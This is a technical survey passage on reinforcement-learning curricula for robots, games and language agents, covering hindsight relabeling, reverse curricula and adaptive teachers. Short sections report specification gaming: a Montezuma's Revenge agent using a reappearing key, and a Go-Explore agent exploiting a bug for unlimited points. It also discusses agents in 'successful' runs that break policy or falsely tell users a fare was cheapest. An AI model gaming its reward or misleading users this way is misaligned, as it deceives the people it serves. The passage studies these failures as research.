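Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabeled robot episodes during training. Their policies were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The models first learned from a few human demonstrations, then practised new tasks with GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group.

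The team used two restricted questions to relabel failed episodes, rather than having a vision-language model caption each one and using the caption as the new instruction. Captioning would be simple, but a model asked for a caption will usually produce one, even if the robot only moved by accident, and the caption may not fit the scene.

When a group of eight attempts at the same instruction has an average reward below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt at random and gives the vision-language model the video and a list of the objects present. The model must write one instruction of under 20 words, or answer "Nothing" if the gripper did not visibly touch anything. A second query then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for "unsure". The eight have to share an instruction because GRPO learns from differences within the group.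 Removing any one of the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the gains.

The relabeled group adds a second term to the training objective:

L = L_original + λ min(L_hindsight, c)

The first term is ordinary GRPO with the reward for the commanded task. The weight λ and the cap c limit how much the relabeled data can contribute.

The robot chose its actions under a different instruction, so the second term also needs an off-policy correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios across all steps so far. Over a long episode this product shrinks to nearly zero (its median was about 2 × 10⁻¹²), which would give most of the data practically no weight. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable.

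On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with familiar scenes and changed instructions, the method matched the final performance of plain GRPO after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. In control experiments, rewording the original instruction, rescoring episodes under the original instruction, and assigning random rewards each gave little improvement over GRPO. A learned reward for partial progress also did worse than relabeling. The benefit therefore depends on pairing an episode with an instruction that fits it.

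On a physical Franka arm, the task was to put a green container in a bowl. The starting policy never succeeded and often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 practice attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% with GRPO alone. Each method had only one training run on the real robot, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

The most relevant result on unintended goals comes from a simulated task, "close the microwave". The starting policy never succeeded and kept reaching for a mug. The relabeled instructions included putting the mug inside and pulling the door open. Practice on these substitute goals did not displace the intended one in this task, even though opening the door is the opposite of the command. Success rose to 94%, and the policy stopped reaching for the mug when given the original command. When the team shuffled the new instructions among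 groups but changed nothing else, success fell to 0%. This is only one task, and the objective included the reward for closing the door throughout.

Dropping that reward might matter a great deal. The team adapted an older method that only imitates relabeled episodes, with an added contrastive term. By step 20, it reached 1.5% success on one set of tasks, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the team's own method. The older method differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing reward.

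Xu and colleagues give no error rate for their labels. They show one clear mistake, in which the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl and the relabeled instruction was to pour out the bottle's contents. A relabeling model about an eighth the size preserved most of the gains, which suggests training can tolerate some bad labels.

### Testing the new task, or keeping the old one

A rewritten request is easier to trust if the agent can be tested on it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite the task to fit a failed run, then run the agent again on the new task and grade the result. About half of the originally failing cases then pass. BREW writes lessons into a library of documents that the agent consults later, without changing the model's weights. The original failure still contributes a note on what went wrong.

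| Benchmark | BREW without relabeling | BREW with relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use), with o3 | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.8% | 48.5% |

The improvement is consistent, but each benchmark had only 20 or 30 training tasks. Relabeling also gives the system extra runs to learn from, about ten on OSWorld, and the comparison doesn't show how much ten more ordinary runs would have helped.

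*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the outcome of a long run for credit assignment, or working out which actions mattered, without creating a new task to train on. After the run ends, the model computes the probability of each action under the original prompt, and again under a prompt that replaces the task with an instruction to reach the page or observation where the run ended. Dividing the second probability by the first shows whether including the outcome in the prompt makes the action more likely. An earlier paper, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), used the second probability alone, so an action could score highly just because it was always likely.

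RELACE divides each ratio by the run's average, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the original task's discounted return by that number. If the original reward is zero, the product is zero, so a failed run never becomes a success, but the model still learns nothing from a group in which every run fails. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RELACE succeeded on 96.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 79.4% in WebShop, a simulated store. The published figures for GRPO are 77.9% and 71.4%.

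### An expensive flight, relabeled as a success

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Boston to Chicago. The fares are $120, $180 and $340, and the agent books the $340 flight, so the run fails. A relabeling model then generates the instruction "book a flight from Boston to Chicago", a judge finds that the run satisfies it, and the run counts as a success.

What the policy learns about the original request depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose five of eight runs book the $340 flight and three never complete a booking. Under the original request, all eight get zero, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Under the new request, the five bookings have an advantage of about +0.7 and the other three about −1.2. The policy learns to complete bookings, with no pressure to choose the cheap fare over the expensive one. In the optimistic case, once the policy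 books regularly, it sometimes picks the $120 flight by chance, and the original reward can then teach it to prefer that flight. This resembles what happened with the microwave.

If training only imitates relabeled successes, nothing marks the $340 booking as wrong for the original request. The original and relabeled requests share most of their words, so learning to book that flight for one could make the agent more likely to book it for the other. This effect is a conjecture, but AgentHER's preference pairs would counteract it because they mark the run as wrong for the original request. Removing the pairs lowered success on WebArena from 26.5% to 24.0%, still well above the 17.8% from training on successful runs alone, so imitation without the pairs did not make that agent worse overall.

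The new request also leaves out the word "cheapest". The best evidence on omitted constraints comes from *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write text under several constraints at once, such as length, format and required words. When an answer met only some constraints, the method removed the unmet ones from the instruction and stored the answer as a success. It also kept the original instruction with its failing reward, so the same answer counted as a success under one instruction and a failure under the other. The paper tested three models on seven benchmarks, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint. The method beat all the other training methods in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.4% to 79.4%, compared with 73.5% when the reward was based on the share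 of constraints met.

So deleting constraints during training need not teach a model to ignore them. But Zhang and colleagues worked with single answers, not with agents that act over many steps, and their main ablations don't show how much the retained failures contributed. Relabeling also selectively removes the constraints the agent fails to meet. Constraint violations made up 30.7% of the WebArena failures. An agent that always ignores price would produce many relabeled successes in which price doesn't matter. A more specific label, such as "book the most expensive flight", would at least preserve the connection between the request and the fare. A later section covers the formal conditions under which omitted constraints mislead.

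Finally, the agent might have done something harmful along the way, such as adding unwanted insurance or falsely telling the user that $340 was the lowest fare. "Book a flight" would still describe the outcome accurately. AgentHER's first step might discard the run if it recognized the false statement as a major error, but the second judge checks only whether the observations support the new request. The robot method's scoring prompt bases success on the last frame of the video, so an attempt that knocked over a glass could still get the top score. RELACE removes all negative step-level corrections from successful runs to protect useful actions from noise, but this also protects any harmful steps in those runs.

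Such runs are probably common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models' customer-service runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs, depending on the model and the domain, contained a violation such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. GPT-5 judged the runs, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a set of more than 1,300 web-agent runs, experts recorded unintended side effects separately from success, since a successful run can still have them. Neither study involved relabeling, but they suggest that checking only outcomes would let many flawed runs into the training data, and a model trained to imitate those runs would copy the bad steps along with the good ones. Neither Ding nor Xu and colleagues measured whether their trained agents take such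 bad steps more often.

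## Starting near the goal: experiments with reverse curricula

Relabeling produces successes by changing what counts as success. A *reverse curriculum* instead changes where the agent starts, while keeping the designer's goal and reward. The first episodes begin right beside the goal, and later ones begin progressively farther away. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the approach to an early method called learning from easy missions.

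### Why working backward is faster

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each with two options, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2^20). If the agent instead starts at the last choice, with the first 19 already made correctly, it succeeds half the time and should find the right option in about two attempts. It can then start at the 19th choice, where its chance is again one in two because it already knows what to do at the 20th. Moving the start back one choice at a time turns the task into 20 searches at even odds, which take about 40 attempts in total.

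Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tested backward starts on a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, in which every wrong move sends the agent over the edge. The number of moves needed to learn the walk grew exponentially with its length when the agent always started at the beginning, but only as the square of the length when it started near the goal and the start was gradually moved back. The growth is quadratic because a longer walk needs proportionally more attempts, and each attempt takes longer as the start moves back.

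The arithmetic holds only if the agent remembers the later choices while it learns the earlier ones, and if somebody can start it at the 19th choice. Much of the research concerns these two conditions.

### Growing the starts outward from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, needed only one example of the finished task, such as a ring at the bottom of its peg. Their algorithm begins with a list of starts that contains just this goal state, then repeats four steps:

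1. Pick states from the list and take 50 random actions from each, recording every state along the way, until there are 10,000. Keep 200 of them, chosen at random, as new starts.
2. Add 100 starts that were useful in earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget them.
3. Train the policy from all of these starts.
4. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and use them as the list for the next round.

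The method uses random actions because randomly chosen positions are often physically impossible. A small change to the joint angles of a seven-jointed arm can put its hand inside a nearby object, whereas any state the arm reaches by acting is possible. The last step applies the idea that an agent learns most from tasks with an intermediate success rate.

The team tested the algorithm in simulation on two mazes and two tasks for a robot arm. One arm task was to fit a ring over a tight peg, and the other was to insert a key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. The policy had to reach the goal from anywhere in a wide area. The baseline used the same learning algorithm but drew its starts evenly from that whole area. It succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starts very close to the goal. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the test starts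 and the key was already in the hole in 22%, so the baseline failed from many of the easy starts too. The reverse curriculum learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. Without the filter in step 4, it still beat the baseline but learned more slowly.

As with the Fetch arm, a reward for getting closer to the goal didn't help. It made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task, where the arm has to make movements that don't reduce the distance.

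In one of the mazes, some baseline policies also failed because they learned to reach the goal from only one side. Few early episodes succeeded, and when those few happened to start on the same side of the goal, the policy learned to move in the direction that had worked, wherever it started. Spreading the starts around the goal made this mistake less likely.

The algorithm requires an environment that the designer can reset to any state, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real robot. It also requires actions that are roughly reversible. If the route to the goal passes through a one-way door, random steps from the goal can never go back through it, so the curriculum will never include starts on the other side. Even without such barriers, the starts spread evenly in all directions, which wastes effort when the starts that matter are far away in one direction.

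### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

A recorded demonstration removes the need for reversibility, because every state in it is known to lead to the goal. Salimans and Chen used one to train an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

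Salimans and Chen (2018) recorded a 15-minute game of Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500. The agent began near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the human score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved a little further back, until the agent was playing from the beginning. It was trained only to maximize the score, not to copy the recorded moves. The final agent scored 74,500, while the best earlier published result was 41,098.

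This impressive result comes from one successful run, which took 128 graphics processors two weeks. According to the notes published with the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, other runs failed, and this one had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through. The method also did not work on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The agent's skill was brittle too, since its average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, though this was still better than earlier methods.

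About four and a half minutes into the agent's game, a key reappears, and the agent uses it to take a route that isn't in the demonstration. OpenAI's description, released with the code, says the agent is exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the old game on a modern computer. In their paper, published later in 2018, Salimans and Chen instead say that the key returns after enough time has passed, a feature of the game they hadn't known about. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied their stated objective without achieving its purpose, includes the case but notes that the game's designers may have intended the key to return. This is therefore a weak example of an agent exploiting its reward. In a better example from the same list and the same game, an agent trained with another algorithm, Go-Explore, used a bug to stay in a treasure room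 indefinitely and collect unlimited points.

### When backward starts help and when they hurt

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, developed a similar method independently and analyzed when it should work. They considered an agent moving through a network of places toward a target. Let M be the greatest distance from the target, α the chance that a step brings the agent closer, and m the distance by which the start moves back at each stage. Ignoring constant factors, the amount of experience needed is

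- at least M × α^(−M/2) with the usual start
- at most (M²/m) × α^(−m) with backward starts

With M = 40, α = ½ and m = 1, these come to about 42 million and 3,200. Starting at random points along the demonstration gives M³/α, or 128,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having some starts near the goal. Working backward saves a further factor of M, which matters more in longer tasks. The proof assumes that distance alone determines how long the agent takes to reach the target, which is rarely true of real tasks.

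Resnick and colleagues also describe a maze where backward starts should hurt learning. The demonstration takes a long route through a large basin, but a much shorter route leads directly from the usual start. An agent trained backward spends most of its early episodes in the basin, so it is less likely to find the short route than an agent that always begins at the usual start. A single demonstration also helps little when the starting point varies widely, because most starts will be far from any state in the demonstration.

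Their experiments roughly match the analysis. On 100 mazes, agents trained with backward starts came within five steps of the shortest path in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of mazes and demonstrations. Starting from random points along the demonstration worked about as well, with 91% to 98% success. Florensa and colleagues' method, which uses no demonstration, succeeded in 51% to 77% of cases, and training from the usual start never succeeded. None of these agents could solve new mazes.

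The order mattered much more in Pommerman, a four-player game in which players blow up walls and each other. When the only reward was for winning or losing, an agent trained from backward starts became a strong player, while agents trained from random starts along the demonstration or from the usual start learned almost nothing. On ten new maps, the agent trained from backward starts won 416 of 1,000 games against three copies of the program that had supplied the demonstrations. An equally strong player would win about 250. Backward starts also worked, though less consistently, when the demonstration followed the runner-up instead of the winner.

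### Partial solutions for language models

A language model's state is just the text so far, so it is easy to reset. Researchers can start a model near the end of a mathematics problem by putting most of a worked solution in its prompt and letting it write the rest. The verifier still checks only the final answer.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, cut each solution at five or six points and used the cuts as starting points. They first trained in stages, from the latest cut to the earliest, but performance dropped sharply at each change of stage, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the short completions. Their final method, R3, mixes all the starting points throughout training. With Llama2-7B, average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks was 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.8%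 with stages and 65.6% with the mixture. Strict backward order therefore worked less well than mixing the starting points, the opposite of the result in Pommerman.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) kept the easy-to-hard order but gave each problem its own schedule. Its method, AdaBack, reveals a random share of the solution, say 60%. The next share is between 60% and 100% if the model's average reward on that problem falls below a threshold, and between 0% and 60% otherwise. AdaBack occasionally reveals nothing, so the model also practises the problem as it will appear in the test.

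The first test of AdaBack was an artificial task much like the 20 choices above. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits, and the second bit of each pair has to satisfy a rule that depends on the pair before it. A model that knows only the format gets everything right about once in 65,536 attempts. With AdaBack, a model with one billion parameters learned the task in under 700 training steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, applied after the model was trained to imitate the solutions, never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. R3 still made mistakes after more than 16,000 steps.

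The gains on mathematics problems are smaller. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved. Every model first imitated the worked solutions, then trained with or without AdaBack.

| Test set | 1B model, ordinary | 1B model, AdaBack | 3B model, ordinary | 3B model, AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 36.7 | 43.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
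| GSM8K problems joined in pairs | 6.9 | 11.3 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7.4 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR (harder problems) | 7.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 |

AdaBack helped the smaller model everywhere, but it helped the larger one only where that model still had much to learn. It gave no benefit to some models that could already solve nearly all the training problems. In a direct comparison, R3 was slightly better on GSM8K and AdaBack was better on DeepScaleR. Amani and colleagues think an ordered curriculum helps when easy cases are rare and solutions are long, and the Backplay analysis predicts the same. GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, so a mixture of starting points already includes many easy ones.

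Newer models still fail completely on many problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer within 32 attempts on fewer than half of the problems in a common training set. They collected problems the model almost never solved and looked for ways to train on them. Rewarding more varied text made the output increasingly random but did not make more problems solvable.

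Adding easier problems, which the model solved 30% or 60% of the time, sped up progress on the hard problems at first, but that progress then stopped at a lower level than with the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of training to keep improving the model on problems that already earn reward, at the expense of the rest. Choosing tasks by solve rate can therefore favor problems that do little to help the model learn the ones it can't yet solve.

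Their own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), adds the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and instructs the model to build on it. The opening has a fixed length, so POPE doesn't move the start back gradually. The model trains on a mix of these guided problems and the same problems without the opening. After this training, it could solve about 13% more of the hard problems within eight attempts than after training on any of the mixtures of hard and easy problems. On recent competition problems, the model got up to 58% right on a single attempt, compared with 48% before training, though ordinary training might account for part of that gain.

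The model never learns to write the hint itself, so it isn't obvious why practice with a hint should help without one. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model often backtracks and reconsiders the hint as it reasons, which takes it through states it could also reach unaided, and that what it learns in those states carries over to attempts without the hint.

### What a demonstration settles about the goal

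A reverse curriculum leaves little opportunity for task drift because every practice task is the last part of the task the designer specified, and the final stage is the whole task.

The demonstration determines where episodes begin and shows that success is possible from there, but the reward determines which behavior training reinforces. That is why an agent could learn to win at Pommerman from a losing player's record, and why the Montezuma agent left the demonstrated route when the key reappeared. If the reward measures only the outcome, an agent trained from a careful, honest demonstration may not learn to act carefully or honestly.

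Partial solutions also allow shortcuts. If the revealed text contains the answer, a model can earn full reward by copying it. Copying stops working as the revealed part shrinks, which is a good reason to move the starting point all the way back to the beginning, or at least to include some problems with no revealed text, as POPE does.

Backward starts also don't reveal which of two goals the agent has learned if both lead to the same place. In the video game where the coin always lay at the far end of the level, starting near the coin would also mean starting near the end, so every episode would reward "get the coin" and "go to the end" equally. Varied starts can rule out some proxies. An agent that has learned only to move right will fail when it starts to the right of the goal, much like the one-sided policies in Florensa and colleagues' maze. But the designer has to move the coin to separate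 it from the end of the level, and a curriculum that changes only the starts doesn't do that.

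## Teachers that choose tasks of the right difficulty: experiments in simulation

A reverse curriculum works backward from one known goal, but designers often want an agent that can handle a wide range of tasks, such as reaching any point in a maze or walking over any terrain. For this, researchers have built teachers that use the student's record of successes and failures to decide what it should practise next. The standard comparison is uniform sampling, which draws tasks at random from the whole range.

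### Three ways to score a task

The simplest rule is to choose tasks that the student solves sometimes but not always. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a goal as suitable if the current policy's success rate lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The group used the same limits for starting positions in its reverse curriculum.

A *learning-progress* teacher favors tasks on which the student's score is changing. In one version, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, keep a running average Q of the change in score each time the student returns to a task:

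Q ← α × (new score − previous score) + (1 − α) × Q

The teacher then picks each task with probability proportional to exp(|Q|/τ), where τ controls how strongly the teacher favours tasks with large changes in score. It uses the absolute value because a falling score means the student is forgetting the task and should practise it again.

*Learnability* is the product p(1 − p), which appeared in the first section as the variance of a yes-or-no reward. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) derived it as a teaching rule from two simple models of learning. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) explain the product intuitively, with p as the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from and 1 − p as how much the student can still improve.

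The table applies the three scores to six invented tasks.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Between 0.1 and 0.9? | Size of change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.96 | 0.96 | No | 0 | 0.04 |
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Being forgotten | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Just starting to succeed | 0 | 0.08 | No | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
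| Impossible | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

All three scores steer the student away from mastered and impossible tasks. Only learning progress also steers it away from the coin toss, but measuring learning progress requires success rates from two times, and so more attempts. When Florensa and colleagues tried both intermediate difficulty and learning progress on a simulated four-legged robot, the student learned about equally well with either.

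### Gains over uniform sampling

If most goals are out of reach, a teacher that draws goals at random rarely finds a suitable one. Florensa and colleagues therefore trained a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks in which one produces goals and the other learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones. In each round, the policy practised on a mix of new and older goals, and its results provided the labels for retraining both networks. Only about 20% of the generated goals were suitable at any time.

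That was enough for the four-legged robot, which had to reach any requested position in an open area or a U-shaped maze and got a reward only within 0.5 m of it. Over ten runs, it learned faster than with uniform sampling, which spent most episodes on goals that were impossible or still too hard. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal did not improve uniform sampling, because the robot learned to stay still. The robot also learned more slowly without the difficulty filter, when the generator was trained on every attempted goal, whatever the success rate.

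Matiisen and colleagues tested a teacher that chooses tasks by learning progress in Minecraft, using five tasks that ranged from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the four-room task made no progress. An agent with the learning-progress teacher learned about ten times faster than one with uniformly sampled tasks, and about as well as one with a hand-tuned sequence. These results are averages of only three runs.

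Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, extended the idea to tasks that vary continuously. Their student was a simulated two-legged walker, and the teacher, ALP-GMM, chose the height and spacing of stumps on its track. After each episode, the teacher finds the most similar earlier track and computes

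absolute learning progress = |new reward − earlier reward|

The teacher groups the 250 most recent tracks into clusters. It draws 80% of new tracks from clusters with high average progress and the other 20% at random. Over 32 runs, students mastered 39.6% of the test tracks with this teacher and 18.2% with uniform sampling. When the team raised the maximum stump height, which added many impossible tracks, the figures were 34.3% and 12.6%.

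ALP-GMM also beat a hand-made curriculum for this walker. The hand-made version moved steadily toward the hardest tracks and stayed there, so the student forgot the easier ones. With a short-legged walker, for which most tracks were impossible, the hand-made curriculum did better because its designers knew where the easy tracks were.

Li, Li and Hutter (2026) found a similar advantage over uniform sampling in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to walk at up to 4 m/s. Their teacher divided the speeds into eight bands and favored those where the reward per episode was rising. It began with the slow bands, moved to faster ones as the robot improved, and returned to the middle bands when progress in the fastest bands stalled. Uniform sampling spent many episodes at speeds where the robot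 consistently failed. A policy trained on a larger set of speeds and terrains then ran on the physical robot at up to 2.5 m/s over stairs, slopes and gravel, but the study compared teachers only in simulation.

### Alice and Bob

Asymmetric self-play replaces the scoring formula with a second agent. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) calls the teacher Alice and the student Bob, who take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version, Bob then has to return the environment to its original state. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped.

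If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ × t_B

where γ scales the rewards to match those of the designer's task. The two share a limit of t_max steps, so if Bob fails, t_B is set to t_max − t_A. For example, with a limit of 80 steps and γ = 1, one round could end in these ways:

| Outcome of the round | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
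|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is as fast as Alice | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Bob succeeds slowly | 10 | 25 | 15 | −25 |
| Bob fails a short task | 10 | 70 | 60 | −70 |
| Bob fails a long task | 30 | 50 | 20 | −50 |

When Bob fails, Alice's reward is t_max − 2t_A, so every extra step she takes lowers it by two points. Her reward is highest for the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do. Once Bob masters that task, it gives her little or no reward, and she has to find a slightly longer one. In the version with resets, she also cannot set an impossible task if actions have predictable results, because she has just done the task herself.

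Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in small environments with predictable outcomes, this game ends with Bob able to get from any state to any other by the fastest route. Suppose neither agent can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then earn no reward, since a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than necessary on a task she sets. And if Bob were slow on some task she never sets, she could earn a reward by setting it. The argument assumes that each agent can switch to any better strategy, but real training makes small adjustments and can get stuck. In one experiment with a swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

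The team mixed self-play with practice on a target task and ran each experiment ten times. In a maze where the agent had to turn on a light, open a door and reach a flag, Bob needed far fewer target episodes than an agent trained on the target task alone. An Alice that acted at random helped much less. The swimming worm had to collect apples and avoid bombs. With self-play, it earned reward earlier than with two established exploration methods, but it ended at about the same level as with the better of the two. In the strategy game StarCraft, where the target task was to build as many soldiers as possible, the agent trained with self-play ended up building more than one given a bonus for reaching rarely visited states.

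These comparisons don't count self-play episodes because those episodes don't use the target task's reward. That is reasonable if the main constraint is access to the reward, but not if it is simulation time. Florensa and colleagues, who used self-play as a baseline for their goal generator, point out that Alice needed as many episodes as Bob.

### Learning from Alice's moves

Alice's turn also produces a demonstration, which a team at OpenAI used in a much larger experiment, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021). Alice moved objects around a table with a simulated robot arm, and the objects' final arrangement became Bob's goal. Bob started from the same initial arrangement and got 1 point for each object he put in place and 5 more when all of them were in place. Alice got 5 points if Bob failed and 1 for any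 valid goal, with a penalty for moving objects out of the permitted area. Her turns had a fixed length, so, unlike in the 2017 version, she had no incentive to find the shortest task that Bob would fail.

When Bob failed, the method stored Alice's trajectory with its final state as the goal and trained Bob to imitate it. This is relabeling applied to another agent's episode. It skips goals that Bob reached, because Alice may have arrived there by accident and her route may be worse than his. The training objective is

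L = L_RL + 0.5 × L_imitation

The second term has a limit on how far a single update can move Bob toward Alice's actions.

The researchers tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks. Bob learned to solve all of these tasks without training on them directly. The baselines trained directly on a mixture of the test tasks, but learned nothing without a curriculum. The arm learned only to push and flip a single block when the distance to the goal gradually increased, and it learned nothing when more lifting and stacking goals were gradually added. Even with all the hand-made curricula combined, it never learned to lift or stack.

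This success also depended on imitation, since Bob failed every test task when the team removed the imitation term. The hand-made curricula had no demonstrations to imitate, so the comparison does not show whether Alice's choice of goals was better than theirs. It does show that Alice's curriculum and imitation work well together, and nobody had to record the demonstrations. With up to ten varied objects, Bob also set tables and solved some simple puzzles, but capturing a rolling ball and stacking more than three blocks remained difficult. The method needs a simulator, since Bob has to start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice.

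### When the curriculum did not help

Uniform sampling is hard to beat when the student can already solve many randomly drawn tasks. Portelas and colleagues also tested a larger, four-legged walker on the stump tracks. The walker mastered nearly all the tracks with uniform sampling, and ALP-GMM made no significant difference. The hand-made curriculum did worse than any other method. Matiisen and colleagues taught a network to add nine-digit numbers. Choosing tasks by learning progress clearly beat uniform sampling when each task set one maximum length for both numbers. Uniform sampling was competitive when each task set the two lengths separately, probably because the random mixture then contained more easy sums.

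A curriculum may also improve only the worst cases. Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, periodically tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level. Half the training levels come from this set and half are random. In simulated robot navigation with a laser range finder, every method, including uniform sampling, had about the same average success on random solvable levels.

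The differences appeared when the team ran each policy on 10,000 solvable levels, selected those where it did worst, and tested it on them again. The second test matters because a policy can do badly on a level the first time through bad luck. On these levels, Sampling for Learnability beat uniform sampling and several teachers based on estimates of regret, which are covered in the section after next. It also did better overall when four robots shared the space. The method uses extra episodes to measure success rates, so the team gave it fewer training updates where needed to keep total computing time comparable.

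Learning-progress teachers also have a weakness at the start of training. If the student fails every task, no score changes, so the teacher has no basis for choosing a task. In *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020), a student with such a teacher never obtained a positive return on a series of obstructed mazes. The paper proposes a teacher that instead tracks how far the student has mastered each task. With this teacher, a student learned addition from fewer examples than with two of the best learning-progress teachers.

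Sometimes the problem lies in how the student learns. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents for two billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics puzzles. The agents earned more reward when a teacher replayed levels with high estimated regret than when levels were sampled uniformly, but their value estimates became worse at ranking outcomes and their networks' internal representations became less varied. On the most complex puzzles, the teacher kept prioritizing levels that the agents rarely solved.

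The researchers then limited the size of the weights in the student's network and changed how it predicted value, without changing the teacher's rule. Solve rates rose on small, medium and large puzzles, and the combined changes also helped students taught by Sampling for Learnability. A curriculum may therefore stop working because the student has become worse at learning, even if the teacher's rule is sound.

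### Luck, noise and novelty

The coin toss in the table is the simplest task that misleads a teacher. This is one reason Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to environments without randomness.

Learning progress avoids the trap only if the teacher averages rewards before taking the absolute difference. Suppose a task succeeds with a fixed probability p, whatever the student does. Two attempts have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of |new reward − earlier reward| is also 2p(1 − p). This is twice the learnability, and a coin toss gets the maximum score of 0.5. ALP-GMM takes the absolute value before averaging, so more data does not remove the error. If a teacher instead averages 100 earlier attempts and 100 new ones, then takes the absolute difference between the two averages, a coin toss scores only about 0.06.

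Li and colleagues saw a related problem on the walking robot. Scores on hard tasks fluctuated a lot early in training, so a teacher that used the absolute value of progress gave easy tasks too little practice at first and later overreacted to small swings in their scores. Counting only improvements worked better. But Matiisen and colleagues found that using the absolute value improved almost every version of their teacher by preventing forgetting. The better choice seems to depend on whether noise or forgetting is the larger problem.

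Small samples also make some goals look suitable because of a lucky success. Florensa and colleagues estimated most success rates from at most four attempts, so a single success was enough. In four attempts, a goal that the student reaches 2% of the time would pass about 8% of the time. For language models, *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) multiplies the estimated p(1 − p) by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts. This corrects the estimate on average but does not make individual estimates less noisy.

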